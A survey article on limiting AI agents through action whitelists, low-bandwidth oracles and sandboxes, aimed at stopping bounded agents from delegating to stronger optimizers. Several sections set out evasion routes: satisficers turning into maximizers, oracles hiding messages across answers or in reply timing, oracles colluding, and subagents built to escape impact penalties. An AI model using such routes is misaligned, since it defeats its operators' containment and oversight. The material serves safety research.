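# Restricted action spaces and action whitelists as barriers to delegation by AI agents

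## Bounded agents, delegation and the three kinds of restriction

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its action space is the set of all actions open to it. Designers can restrict that space with an action whitelist, an explicit list of permitted actions, and have the system refuse everything else. They can also limit the agent's output to a few bits, or run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. One reason for these restrictions is to limit delegation, in which an agent pursues its goal by building, starting, instructing or recruiting another optimizer. That optimizer may not share the restraint the designers gave the agent.

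The worry is greatest for bounded agents, which designers have tried to make moderate by having them pursue a goal only up to some limit and stop at "good enough". If the easiest way to reach that point is through a subagent (an agent that another agent creates or recruits to serve its goal), and the subagent searches harder and does not stop, then the limit on the first agent gives no protection. Delegation between AI systems already happens. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to serve a goal that came from another AI agent rather than a human. This does not settle whether a bounded agent would delegate in this way, but the argument that it might is fifteen years old.

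### Satisficers and maximizers

The argument uses expected utility. Utility is a number that scores how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.

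*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) illustrates the difference with paperclips. Each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, and the satisficer's threshold is 9. The satisficer is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximizer with the same utility function keeps turning whatever it can reach into paperclips. Capping the maximizer's utility at some number of paperclips does not make it stop, because it can always recount them to become slightly more certain of the total.

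So the satisficer looks like much the safer design. Armstrong's claim was that it may not stay a satisficer, and the claim starts from an inequality. Write U for the utility function and E for expectation:

E(U | there exists an agent maximizing U) ≥ E(U | there exists an agent satisficing U)

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes takes a different one, which lowers its expected utility. Armstrong allows one exception, when other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

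Suppose a satisficer has a strategy S that would reach its threshold. A maximizer in charge of S can expect to do at least as well, so turning into a maximizer and letting it carry out S also reaches the threshold, and the satisficer can accept that plan. Armstrong adds that if S is complicated and the transformation is simple, the transformation is easier.

The inequality shows that handing the job to a maximizer is acceptable, but not that it is easy. Ease is an engineering assumption, plausible for an agent that already rewrites its own code and much less so for one that would have to invent a maximizer from scratch to do a small job. The definition of a satisficer also does not determine which of several acceptable options it takes.

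*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that any choice a maximizer makes is acceptable to a satisficer. Let g be a function that equals 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. A satisficer maximizes g(E(U)). If a maximizer prefers policy p to policy q, then E(U | p) > E(U | q), and because g never decreases, g(E(U | p)) ≥ g(E(U | q)), so a satisficer may also choose p. The converse is false, because when both policies meet the threshold, a satisficer may choose q but a maximizer may not.

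### Sally the Satisficer

That proof shows that the satisficer may change, but not that it has a reason to. BruceyB, a commenter on the 2011 post, constructed a case in which the satisficer can meet its target only by changing.

Sally the Satisficer, who has a threshold of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she goes home with 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10 instead. Before the toss, Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected utility is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected utility would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer.

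Sally's problem comes from deciding one move at a time. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that chooses its whole strategy before the toss would plan to refuse the first prize, without rewriting itself. Armstrong agreed, but concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations.

Several readers reasonably objected that this depends on how one defines satisficing. Armstrong's agent in effect cares about min(E[paperclips], 9), which averages first and then applies the cutoff. One could equally apply the cutoff to each outcome before averaging, E[min(paperclips, 9)], so that no outcome counts for more than 9. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of 10, which satisfies the first agent. The same gamble is worth practically nothing to the second agent, so a paperclip maximizer, which would accept it, would be a poor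 replacement for that agent. The second definition also solves Sally's problem, because the prize of 10 counts as 9, both routes come to 8.5, and she gains nothing by rewriting herself.

Armstrong answered that an agent with a built-in cutoff is already a maximizer of a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about terminology. This seems right, though the choice of definition matters to anyone who has to build such an agent. The capped agent has no reason to make an *uncapped* paperclip maximizer. But it has another problem, which *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, illustrates with an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance, so it can always use more resources, or a more capable helper, to raise the probability.

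Other definitions try to rule out the extreme plan with an upper bound. The "doubly bounded satisficer" of Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) must keep its expected utility between a floor q and a ceiling r. It will not in general turn into a maximizer, because a maximizer might overshoot r. But Armstrong concedes that such an agent could still follow an extreme plan if it were deliberately inefficient enough to keep its expected utility within the bounds. The later SatisfIA project, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, aims to build agents that fulfill goals stated as constraints and do not maximize any objective function.

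### Approving one's own way of deciding

The alignment literature uses two terms to describe what goes wrong with the satisficer. A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it can approve the construction of another agent that decides in the same way. *Reflective stability* calls it reflectively stable if the agent will construct *only* successors that think the same way in the relevant respect.

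A paperclip maximizer is reflectively stable about paperclips, since an agent with any other goal would make fewer of them. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it is willing to build another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable. It has no reason to pass on its moderation, so it may instead build a maximizer whose results it expects to meet its threshold.

Armstrong's 2017 post on doubly bounded satisficers goes further and denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the result depends on the game. No satisficer of Sally's kind reaches 9 in her game, so she cannot approve one, though she could in an easier game. Either way, the failure of stability is enough to be a safety problem. The broader study of which properties agents preserve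 in their successors is called tiling, and Demski's *Understanding Trust* presents it partly as a way to examine whether an AI system's safety properties last over time.

Denying a satisficer access to its own code would not stop it from building a maximizer somewhere else, as a commenter on the 2011 post pointed out. Another commenter thought this was the real problem, because a simple way to satisfice is often to build a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can, and the minion may continue unsupervised after its maker is satisfied.

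Arbital describes the same scenario in human terms, with a sufficiently advanced intelligence that at some point gets lazy and builds an artificial general intelligence to do the work, since that takes only a bounded amount of effort. The entry also gives smaller cases that no ban on self-modification would catch. Even a thermostat adds a little optimization to the world, because it forces one part of the environment toward a particular temperature. At many steps in the agent's own reasoning, taking the top-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. According to the entry, a satisficer that looks mild is sure to stay mild only if every step of its thinking runs locally on fixed, known algorithms that do not maximize, and if it sets up no computation in its environment more complicated than a pocket calculator.

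A reader commenting on Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) suggested hiding the source code from the AI. The reply was that secrecy adds another point of failure, that the AI might work out facts about itself by watching how it runs, and that a world which has built one AI will have plenty of tools available for building others. The last objection is stronger now than it was in 2015, because an agent with internet access can start a capable model without building anything.

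### Narrowing what the agent can do

The 2015 post also shows why it is hard to write the restriction into the goal. An AI told to achieve X using only so many computer cycles can use those cycles to create a subagent that pursues X and has no such limit. It can evade a cap on energy the same way. Switching off the original agent afterwards achieves little, because the subagents are still running and the original has no incentive to shut them down. Designers cannot simply forbid subagents, because nobody has a definition of "subagent" that a capable agent could not get around.

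A few months later, Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, listed four kinds of control that might help:

- Reduced-impact methods require the AI's interventions to be non-disruptive or undetectable, which would rule out a subagent's existence.
- Reducing the AI's output options to a specific set can prevent it from creating subagents in the first place.
- Methods for detecting importance would let subagents exist but keep them from having much influence.
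- "Pre-corriged" methods would keep any subagents aligned with the values of the original agent, so that a well-defined goal of dying, if the original had one, could take them all with it.

Armstrong said the last two were particularly tricky. A formal measure of importance has to match what people mean by the word, and no one has clearly defined a "die" goal.

The second item, which the post covers in a single sentence, is the proposal behind restricted action spaces. It is attractive because it seems to need no theory of what a subagent is. The designers have to know that the permitted options, which may be few, include no way to make something dangerous, but they don't have to recognize every dangerous thing the agent might make. The proposal also doesn't require changing the agent's motives. A satisficer can remain willing to accept a maximizer's help, as long as it has no means of getting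 it.

A commenter, AlexMennen, suspected that preventing a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing control methods that leave it no incentive to create them. Armstrong, who had proposed the idea, suspected so too but thought it still worth a bit of attention.

"A specific set" can mean more than one thing in practice, and the restrictions that people have proposed take three forms.

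**A fixed menu**, or action whitelist, limits the agent to options that someone else wrote beforehand. In Armstrong's *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, the agent is an oracle, an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It names the stock, out of 1,000, that it expects to rise most over the coming year. The menu prevents the agent from composing its own actions, such as writing a program, drafting a plan or phrasing a request. The agent can still choose among the listed answers, and Armstrong warns that if one of them would lead to the oracle's release and a takeover of the world, the oracle will select it.

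**Low-bandwidth output** limits how much the agent can transmit. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the extreme case, a one-bit answer of "yes" or "no" to a single question. For more general answers, they suggest estimating K, the size of the shortest message that could do harm, and allowing only messages shorter than K. This limits delegation by reducing the room in the output, since a handful of bits cannot hold the code of a new optimizer or a persuasive case for building one.

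A short list of permitted answers restricts both what an agent can say and how much information each answer can carry, so the two restrictions are easy to confuse. But the list doesn't limit the total information sent over repeated actions. An agent choosing among 32 permitted commands can send five bits per choice, or five thousand bits over a thousand choices, without leaving the list. Conversely, the rule that messages must be shorter than K limits their length but not their wording.

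Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes **sandboxes** as computers and simulated environments designed to have no channel through which the program inside could manipulate the world outside. Inside a sandbox, the designers can make the action space as wide as they like. The agent may write code and even build a maximizer, provided the maximizer is confined to the sandbox too. This is the only one of the three restrictions that allows delegation and relies on containing the result.

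In its purest form, a sandbox has no output. If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* gives the example of computers under a dozen meters of concrete that nobody may ever approach, which is safe but useless. Any sandbox that people would want to run has to let something out, and designers usually combine restrictions by putting a sandbox around the machine and limiting its output to a menu or a number of bits. The output can still have the effects that the restriction was meant to prevent, through three indirect channels: people can read the output and act on it in ways that change events, people can carry out steps that the agent cannot take itself, and permitted code or tools can do things that are not on the list of allowed actions.

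## The case for a short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the fullest argument for a short list of permitted answers in their proposal for a low-bandwidth oracle, which combines a fixed list with a limit on the information each answer can carry. They assume that the system is perfectly confined, so it can affect the world only through its answers, but that it may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its available answers would eventually lead to its release. They start from this worst case because nobody knows how powerful future systems will be or how easily they could manipulate a reader through an answer, and a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in easier ones.

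### The escape action and the list

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent's choices in terms of states, actions and rewards. It begins just after a person, the operator, has asked the oracle a question. The oracle picks an output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Most of the ordinary outputs end the run. The escape action, e, frees the oracle and earns the highest possible reward, so any oracle intelligent enough to find e will choose it.

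In the low-bandwidth design, the designers draw up a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} of allowed answers and leave out anything that might lead to escape, including e. The oracle would still earn more from e but can no longer choose it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried about release, but their model also covers delegation if e stands for any output that ends with a stronger optimizer at work, meaning a system that searches harder than the oracle for ways to reach the goal. If no answer in L leads to a stronger optimizer, then no agent that chooses once from L can start one, whatever its goal and however it decides. This is an advantage over trying to make the agent moderate, because the result doesn't depend on whether a satisficer would accept a maximizer's help or on which definition of satisficing its designers had in mind.

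The difficulty then lies entirely in writing L, the list of permitted answers. A 5-bit answer has 2⁵ = 32 possible values, few enough for a careful person to think through the consequences of each, but a 20-bit answer has more than a million. When the list is too long to check, the operators can allow every message shorter than K, the length of the shortest harmful message, without reading it. This bound is only as reliable as the estimate of K, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating it.

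### Rewards that end with the answer

The list defines only part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. Suppose L is a list of companies on a stock exchange and the operators want to know which stock will do best over the next week. They can use the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen stock at the end of the week. With 32 companies, the best stock earns 31/31 = 1, the second best earns 30/31 and the worst earns 0. The operators act on the pick, watch the market for a week, give the oracle its reward and end the run.

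Some answers are harder to judge. If L lists research projects in machine learning, biotechnology and economics, and the operators fund only the one that the oracle picks as most likely to succeed, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its own choice turns out, which can be an entirely subjective judgment. A short list can therefore be used for complex questions, which is a good part of the case for it.

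Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial in every such scheme that the reward be episodic. An episode is one bounded run of an agent, after which its reward is fixed, and the oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that answered one question a day for a year and cared about its total reward could accept a poor score on some days and use those answers as pieces of a longer message, each harmless alone. If the completed message led to its release, the reward for escaping would outweigh everything it had given up. When each answer's reward is final before the next question, the oracle gains nothing by accepting a poor score.

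The list protects by removing an option, so it works whatever the agent's motives are. Episodic reward leaves the option in place but removes the motive for using it, so it works only if the agent is indifferent to everything after the episode. Once the operators ask more than one question, safety depends on the agent's motives again, which the list was meant to avoid.

### Answers that bring about what they predict

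The operators read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer and act on it, so the answer can change the event it is about. (Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads.) They use a condition called "top answer preserving" to mark the questions for which this does no harm. Let L contain a blank answer, ∅, which amounts to the oracle producing no output. The reward R is top answer preserving if

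argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where o′ ranges over L on both sides. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle had stayed silent. The right side is the answer that scores best when people hear it. If the two are the same, speaking has not changed which answer is right.

Stock picking can easily fail this test. For example, three stocks might be set to gain 5%, 4% and 1% over the week if the oracle stays silent, but investors who hear its pick buy that stock. The first company is large, so naming it adds only 1 percentage point, for a gain of 6%. The second is small and thinly traded, so naming it adds 6 points, for a gain of 10%. Either stock should finish the week in first place if named. But markets are noisy, and the second is more likely to finish first because it would lead by 5 points, while the first would lead by only 2. An oracle that maximizes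 its expected reward therefore names the second stock, although the first would have won had the oracle said nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst questions are those in which the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, so that its answer determines the outcome more than it describes it. This matters for delegation because the operators fund whichever research project the oracle picks from the list, and machine learning is one of the fields Armstrong and O'Rourke mention. If a project on that list would build a stronger optimizer, the oracle can have it built by naming one permitted entry, without a hidden message or persuasion. This is much less alarming than an escape because it is slow and people supervise every stage. Still, whoever writes L has to consider what people will do with each entry, even when the words themselves look harmless.

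### Safe answers that combine into an unsafe one

Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits (1,024 = 2¹⁰). They might create two oracles and ask one for the first 5 bits and the other for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from the same list, L, of 32 safe answers, so together they produce one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. The set of these pairs is written L × L. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that L × L may contain a dangerous message even though L does not.

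The oracles' incentive to produce that message depends on when the operators can check their work. If the operators can verify the first 5 bits alone, they run the first oracle, reward it, terminate it and only then start the second. If they can't judge the first half until they have the second, both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when the operators read the full message. Each can then contribute half of a message that gets both released, which gains them far more than an honest answer would.

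Forecasts are hard to split in this way. To find the week's best performer among 1,024 companies, the operators could sort them into 32 industries of 32 companies each and first ask which industry contains it. But they can't check that answer until the week is over, and by then they can see from the market results which company did best. The division suits problems with separate stages, where someone can test each stage before the next one starts.

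The number of bits grows quickly over ordinary use. One hundred answers at 5 bits each carry 500 bits, or about 62 bytes. Standard encodings of English text use one byte per character, so 62 bytes can hold a short address, such as a web or email address, and a brief instruction. A code designed for the purpose can fit more by using an alphabet of 32 symbols, enough for 26 letters, a space and five punctuation marks. With one character per answer, the same hundred answers can spell out 100 characters.

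An oracle might not send a message even if its answers have room for one. The message has to be decoded, and a person looking at a hundred stock picks won't see a sentence in them, though another AI system that processes the record might. If the operators score each answer, a maximizer that uses a stock pick to encode a letter will also usually have to name the wrong stock and lose reward.

A bounded agent has more freedom here than a maximizer, because more answers are acceptable to it. Take a satisficer whose threshold is an expected reward of 0.9, and suppose that it can foresee how the 32 stocks will rank. By the formula above, the fourth-best stock earns 28/31, or about 0.903, and the fifth-best earns 27/31, or about 0.871, so any of the top four picks meets the threshold. The satisficer can choose among them for any reason, so each answer can carry 2 bits of other information. A hundred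 answers can carry 200 bits, or 25 bytes, which is still enough for a short web address. Moderation and a narrow output channel therefore don't automatically reinforce each other, although this example doesn't show that a satisficer would use its freedom to send a message.

Separating the rewards may not prevent collusion either. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the designs, pointed out that an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about the choices of similar oracles. If it sends its piece of a message, then earlier oracles in equivalent situations probably sent theirs. The message might then be complete during its own episode, when it would still benefit from escape. The commenter saw no clear reason why a superintelligence wouldn't think this way. Every oracle that sends a piece without gaining release loses reward, and attentive operators might notice the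 run of wrong answers in the scores. Satisficers would be harder to catch, because their answers can all look good.

The timing of an answer can also carry information. If an oracle decides when to reply, and the operators' records show the delay to the nearest second, then a choice among 1,024 possible delays (about 17 minutes) carries 10 bits. Added to a 5-bit answer, this triples the bandwidth without changing the list. Operators can prevent this by holding every answer until a fixed time. The blank answer needs the same care, since refusing to answer also conveys information.

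### A short message can point to an optimizer

The idea behind K is sound for messages that have to *contain* a new optimizer, since the parameters of a large AI model take up billions of bytes. If an oracle could delegate only by sending such a message, K would be very large and a 5-bit limit would be far below it.

An oracle can also delegate by pointing to an optimizer that already exists. The sentence "run the large model on this task until done" has 43 characters, so it fits in 43 bytes, or in 43 answers from a 32-entry list if someone reads each answer as a character. The message only has to identify the model and start it, so its length does not depend on how powerful the model is.

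K therefore depends on the oracle's surroundings as much as on the oracle itself. The same 62 bytes may be harmless in a world with no powerful AI systems and dangerous in one where such systems are online and act on short instructions. Systems that take goals from other AI agents already exist, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. An estimate of K can become outdated even if the oracle, its list and its operators stay the same. K can be as low as one bit if somebody has connected the answer "yes" to a program that launches a stronger optimizer.

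*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how little an agent needs to communicate to a powerful subagent. Impact penalties reduce an agent's reward when it changes the world, or its own power over the world, compared with a baseline in which it did nothing. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward if any robot presses a blue button, and its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. This first robot assembles a second from nearby parts, programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely, and gives it legs. None of these steps changes the first robot's distance from the red button, so none incurs a penalty. From then on, the first robot does nothing. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing on that turn, it stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

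Armstrong also analyzed a more general case, in which the subagent cripples the agent with the agent's help. The agent can then only do nothing or ask the subagent to increase some quantity, and the subagent has a different policy for each of these actions. If there are 31 quantities, the agent has 32 actions, which is a 5-bit menu, and each action directs a system that may be far more powerful than the agent. In practice the agent always does nothing. The subagent's programming keeps the agent's measured power equal to the baseline, so the penalty is zero however powerful the subagent becomes.

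This model is limited as evidence against restricted action spaces, because the agent could act freely while it built and programmed the subagent, and gave up its other actions only afterwards. A list that applied from the start would have prevented the construction. But once such a subagent exists and responds to the agent's choices, who built it doesn't matter. Armstrong's general point is that an agent can evade a penalty on its potential actions by restricting its own future actions, so a short list of permitted actions doesn't prove that an agent has little influence. Relying on K requires knowing which systems will receive the output and what they will do in response.

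### Answers that are only probabilities

Another way to narrow the output is to let a system report only probabilities, though this does not necessarily make the message small. A probability rounded to two decimal places can take 101 values and carries about 6.7 bits. With ten decimal places, it carries about 33. A list of 32 answers carries at most 5 bits, so it would be better if low bandwidth were the only aim. The more interesting argument for probabilities is that a question may have only one right answer given the evidence, which leaves the system no choice to make.

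*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases a proposed system called Scientist AI on this argument. The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. The inference machine calculates this probability by averaging over all the plausible theories, weighted by how well each fits the data and how simple it is. It keeps no memory between queries, so two identical queries get the same result.

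The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Under this proposal, a system needs all three to pose the dangers described. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals by design and very few affordances, because its only action is to report its best estimate of a conditional probability. It is also supposed to have no freedom in choosing its output, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle can choose any answer in L. Scientist AI would therefore avoid the slack that the satisficer has in picking stocks.

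Bengio and colleagues identify two situations in which a system can regain the freedom to choose its answer. One arises when a question assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X), which becomes 0/0 when X is impossible. Every answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so a hidden process could pick whichever number had the effects it favored. The operators therefore have to avoid inconsistent questions.

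The other is self-fulfilling predictions. Sometimes only one prediction can come true. In an artificial market that Armstrong and O'Rourke devised, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of what the oracle predicts. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 comes true, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For other questions, several predictions could come true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 comes true because it discourages everyone, and a forecast of 0.9 comes true because it attracts money and effort. A forecast of 0.8 also comes true, though only precariously. Since all three are accurate, the oracle's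 choice among them determines how likely the startup is to succeed.

Heitzig proposes removing that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. A set C qualifies if C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}, where f(C′) is the probability of success once people hear the answer C′. In words, C contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people accepted and acted on C or any subset of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has nothing left to choose.

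The startup example shows the drawback of this approach. If the founder's chances would be 0.4 with no answer, the smallest set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process that generates it starts at 0.4 and drifts down. A variant that treats all the self-fulfilling values equally gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, which is fair but tells the founder very little. The designers still have to choose between the two rules, but they do it openly and in advance.

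Heitzig's proposal also separates how much information an answer could contain from how freely the system can choose that answer, which the term "low bandwidth" tends to merge. There are 5,151 possible intervals with endpoints rounded to two decimal places, so an interval carries about 12 bits, nearly twice as many as a single rounded probability. Yet the oracle has less freedom when it reports the interval, because a rule fixes the answer. Operators can easily count bits, but they can't easily check that a neural network has followed the rule.

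### The 2026 safety case for Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examine what training would produce in a formal safety case published in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward or select the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. They also require the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write rather than simply imitate it. A separate program withholds any answer whose predicted risk of harm is too high. This program also chooses among self-fulfilling answers, using explicit criteria that people can audit, and Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as a candidate for that step.

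The main result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C measures how much training could increase that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous at every level of loss, and training made them a thousand times more common, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to understate risks in a coordinated way across many queries, and very few possible patterns of error would do that. They argue that C is small because training gives no signal that favors those patterns.

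This is almost the reverse of the reasoning about L × L, although both start from the fact that many harmless answers can combine into a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that is searching for such a combination. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system that isn't searching for one will almost never produce it, because many answers would have to fit together. Which argument applies depends on whether training can reliably produce a system that isn't searching. If it can, the bits that accumulate over a hundred questions matter much less. If it can't, restricting each answer to a probability gives little protection, because a hundred probabilities can also carry a long message.

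The safety case is a serious attempt to settle this, but the bound depends on assumptions that experiments have not yet confirmed. It lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts in the training data, but does not give a finished algorithm. The guarantee covers goals that arise inside one predictor, but not human misuse, honest mistakes, or the combined behavior of several interacting predictors, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The gap concerning interacting predictors is similar to the problem of the two 5-bit oracles.

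Scientist AI needs consistent probabilities, which existing models may or may not already give. If the chance of rain is 0.3, and a train is late with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.1 otherwise, the overall chance of a late train must be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. A system that gives those probabilities but answers 0.4 when asked directly has two answers to the same question, and which one it gives depends on how the question is divided up. Scientist AI's training penalizes such conflicts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier language models avoid them without that training, and notes earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules of probability.

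According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors to build an alternative to today's leading AI models. The work was still under way in November 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions of the safety case and describes extensions to agents as a current direction of research. Such an agent would use the predictor to decide what to do, and other software would carry out the actions. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this could also happen unplanned. A user could turn Scientist AI, which only reports probabilities, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then executing each answer.

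## The case for a sealed environment and an agent that gains nothing outside it

A sandbox lets a program act freely inside it but limits how far the effects can reach, whereas a short list of permitted answers limits what a system can send. The designers of a sandbox don't have to examine every possible output in advance, but they must find every route by which information could get out, which computer scientists have known to be hard since the 1970s.

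### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a running program from passing information to any program except its caller. On a shared computer, a customer might want to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program's owner see the data. Total isolation would solve the problem, but it is usually impractical because useful programs rely on other programs.

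Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can use storage, such as a file that another program reads later. It can hide extra information in a legitimate channel, an output it is supposed to have, such as the bill for its services. If the bill can be any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $10.31, it has 32 possible values and can carry 5 bits. A program can also use a covert channel, a feature of the system that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine.

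Lampson's remedy was to list the channels and block each one. There are finitely many, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Covert channels are the hardest to close because they arise from the computer's normal operation and suppressing them tends to slow everything down.

A leak of a few bytes may not matter much to a customer protecting a large database, but it matters more if the confined program is an AI agent, because a 43-byte message can be enough to start a more powerful system elsewhere.

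### What an AI sandbox has to block

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI) under test. Developers learn what a new system can do mainly by testing it, but a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the test, copy itself to other computers or persuade staff to do something dangerous. Running the tests needed to find out whether a system is safe to test may therefore be dangerous.

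Their example is an agent whose only goal is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to reach 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its score field can hold. But if the software around the game can represent larger numbers, the agent could get a higher score by changing it there. It would then have a reason to act outside the game.

Babcock and colleagues set six requirements. A container for such a system should:

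- block unintended inputs and outputs, including information that persists from one test to the next;
- protect logs and debugging records, so that developers see what the system computed and not what it chose to display;
- run checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves, and that it can neither remove nor inspect closely;
- make each run reproducible from the same inputs;
- return the hardware to a clean state after each test;
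- keep simultaneous experiments from communicating with each other.

Disconnecting the computer from every network reduces the number of channels but does little to protect the records or the hardware. Those also matter for delegation, because a copy that survives a reset could act during a later test, and two experiments that can exchange messages could cooperate as two 5-bit oracles might.

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues proposed layering several imperfect barriers, so that a flaw in one would expose only the next, and adding detectors to give developers time to intervene. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported that every major sandboxing product they examined had shown critical flaws within the previous two years. They regarded containment as a tool for testing systems, not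 as a long-term solution. For lasting safety they looked to systems that learn what people value and let their makers correct them.

They also graded containment as light, medium or heavy by how much it burdens the developers. Restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy because it makes the system much less useful and harder to study. A sealed room is also heavy, but it allows much longer answers and can remove the agent's incentive to get out.

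### A door that ends the episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward, a number that people or software assign to its behavior. A capable agent might get more reward by seizing control of whatever assigns it than by doing its task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed to lack this motive, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is myopic in that it maximizes only the reward for its current episode.

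An episode works as follows:

1. The operator enters a room with the computer and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.
4. The operator leaves and can act on what BoMAI wrote. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it.

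Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each of the first six, then leaves. BoMAI's total reward is 4.8, and nothing that happens afterwards should change it. The operator is there to judge work that software can't score, such as an argument or a research plan. Cohen and colleagues don't count the operator's presence as a safety measure.

The room must let no information out while the door is shut. In one proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and a second concrete shell with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, which its designers consider a smaller occupational hazard than coal mining. They dismiss neutrinos as a way for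 information to escape because a human body stops only about one every few years. A large company could afford to build the installation. The designers' argument starts from a list of the ways information can travel through space, so it depends on the physics behind that list being correct.

A causal diagram shows why BoMAI gains nothing by influencing the outside world. BoMAI's actions affect the room, including the operator, and the room affects the reward. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, when the door is open. Any effect an action has through the outside world can therefore reach only rewards in later episodes, which BoMAI doesn't count.

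This setup gives BoMAI no reason to delegate to anything outside the room. BoMAI could print instructions for building a stronger optimizer, but the operator would have to leave the room before following them. By then BoMAI's rewards would be final, so the optimizer could not increase them.

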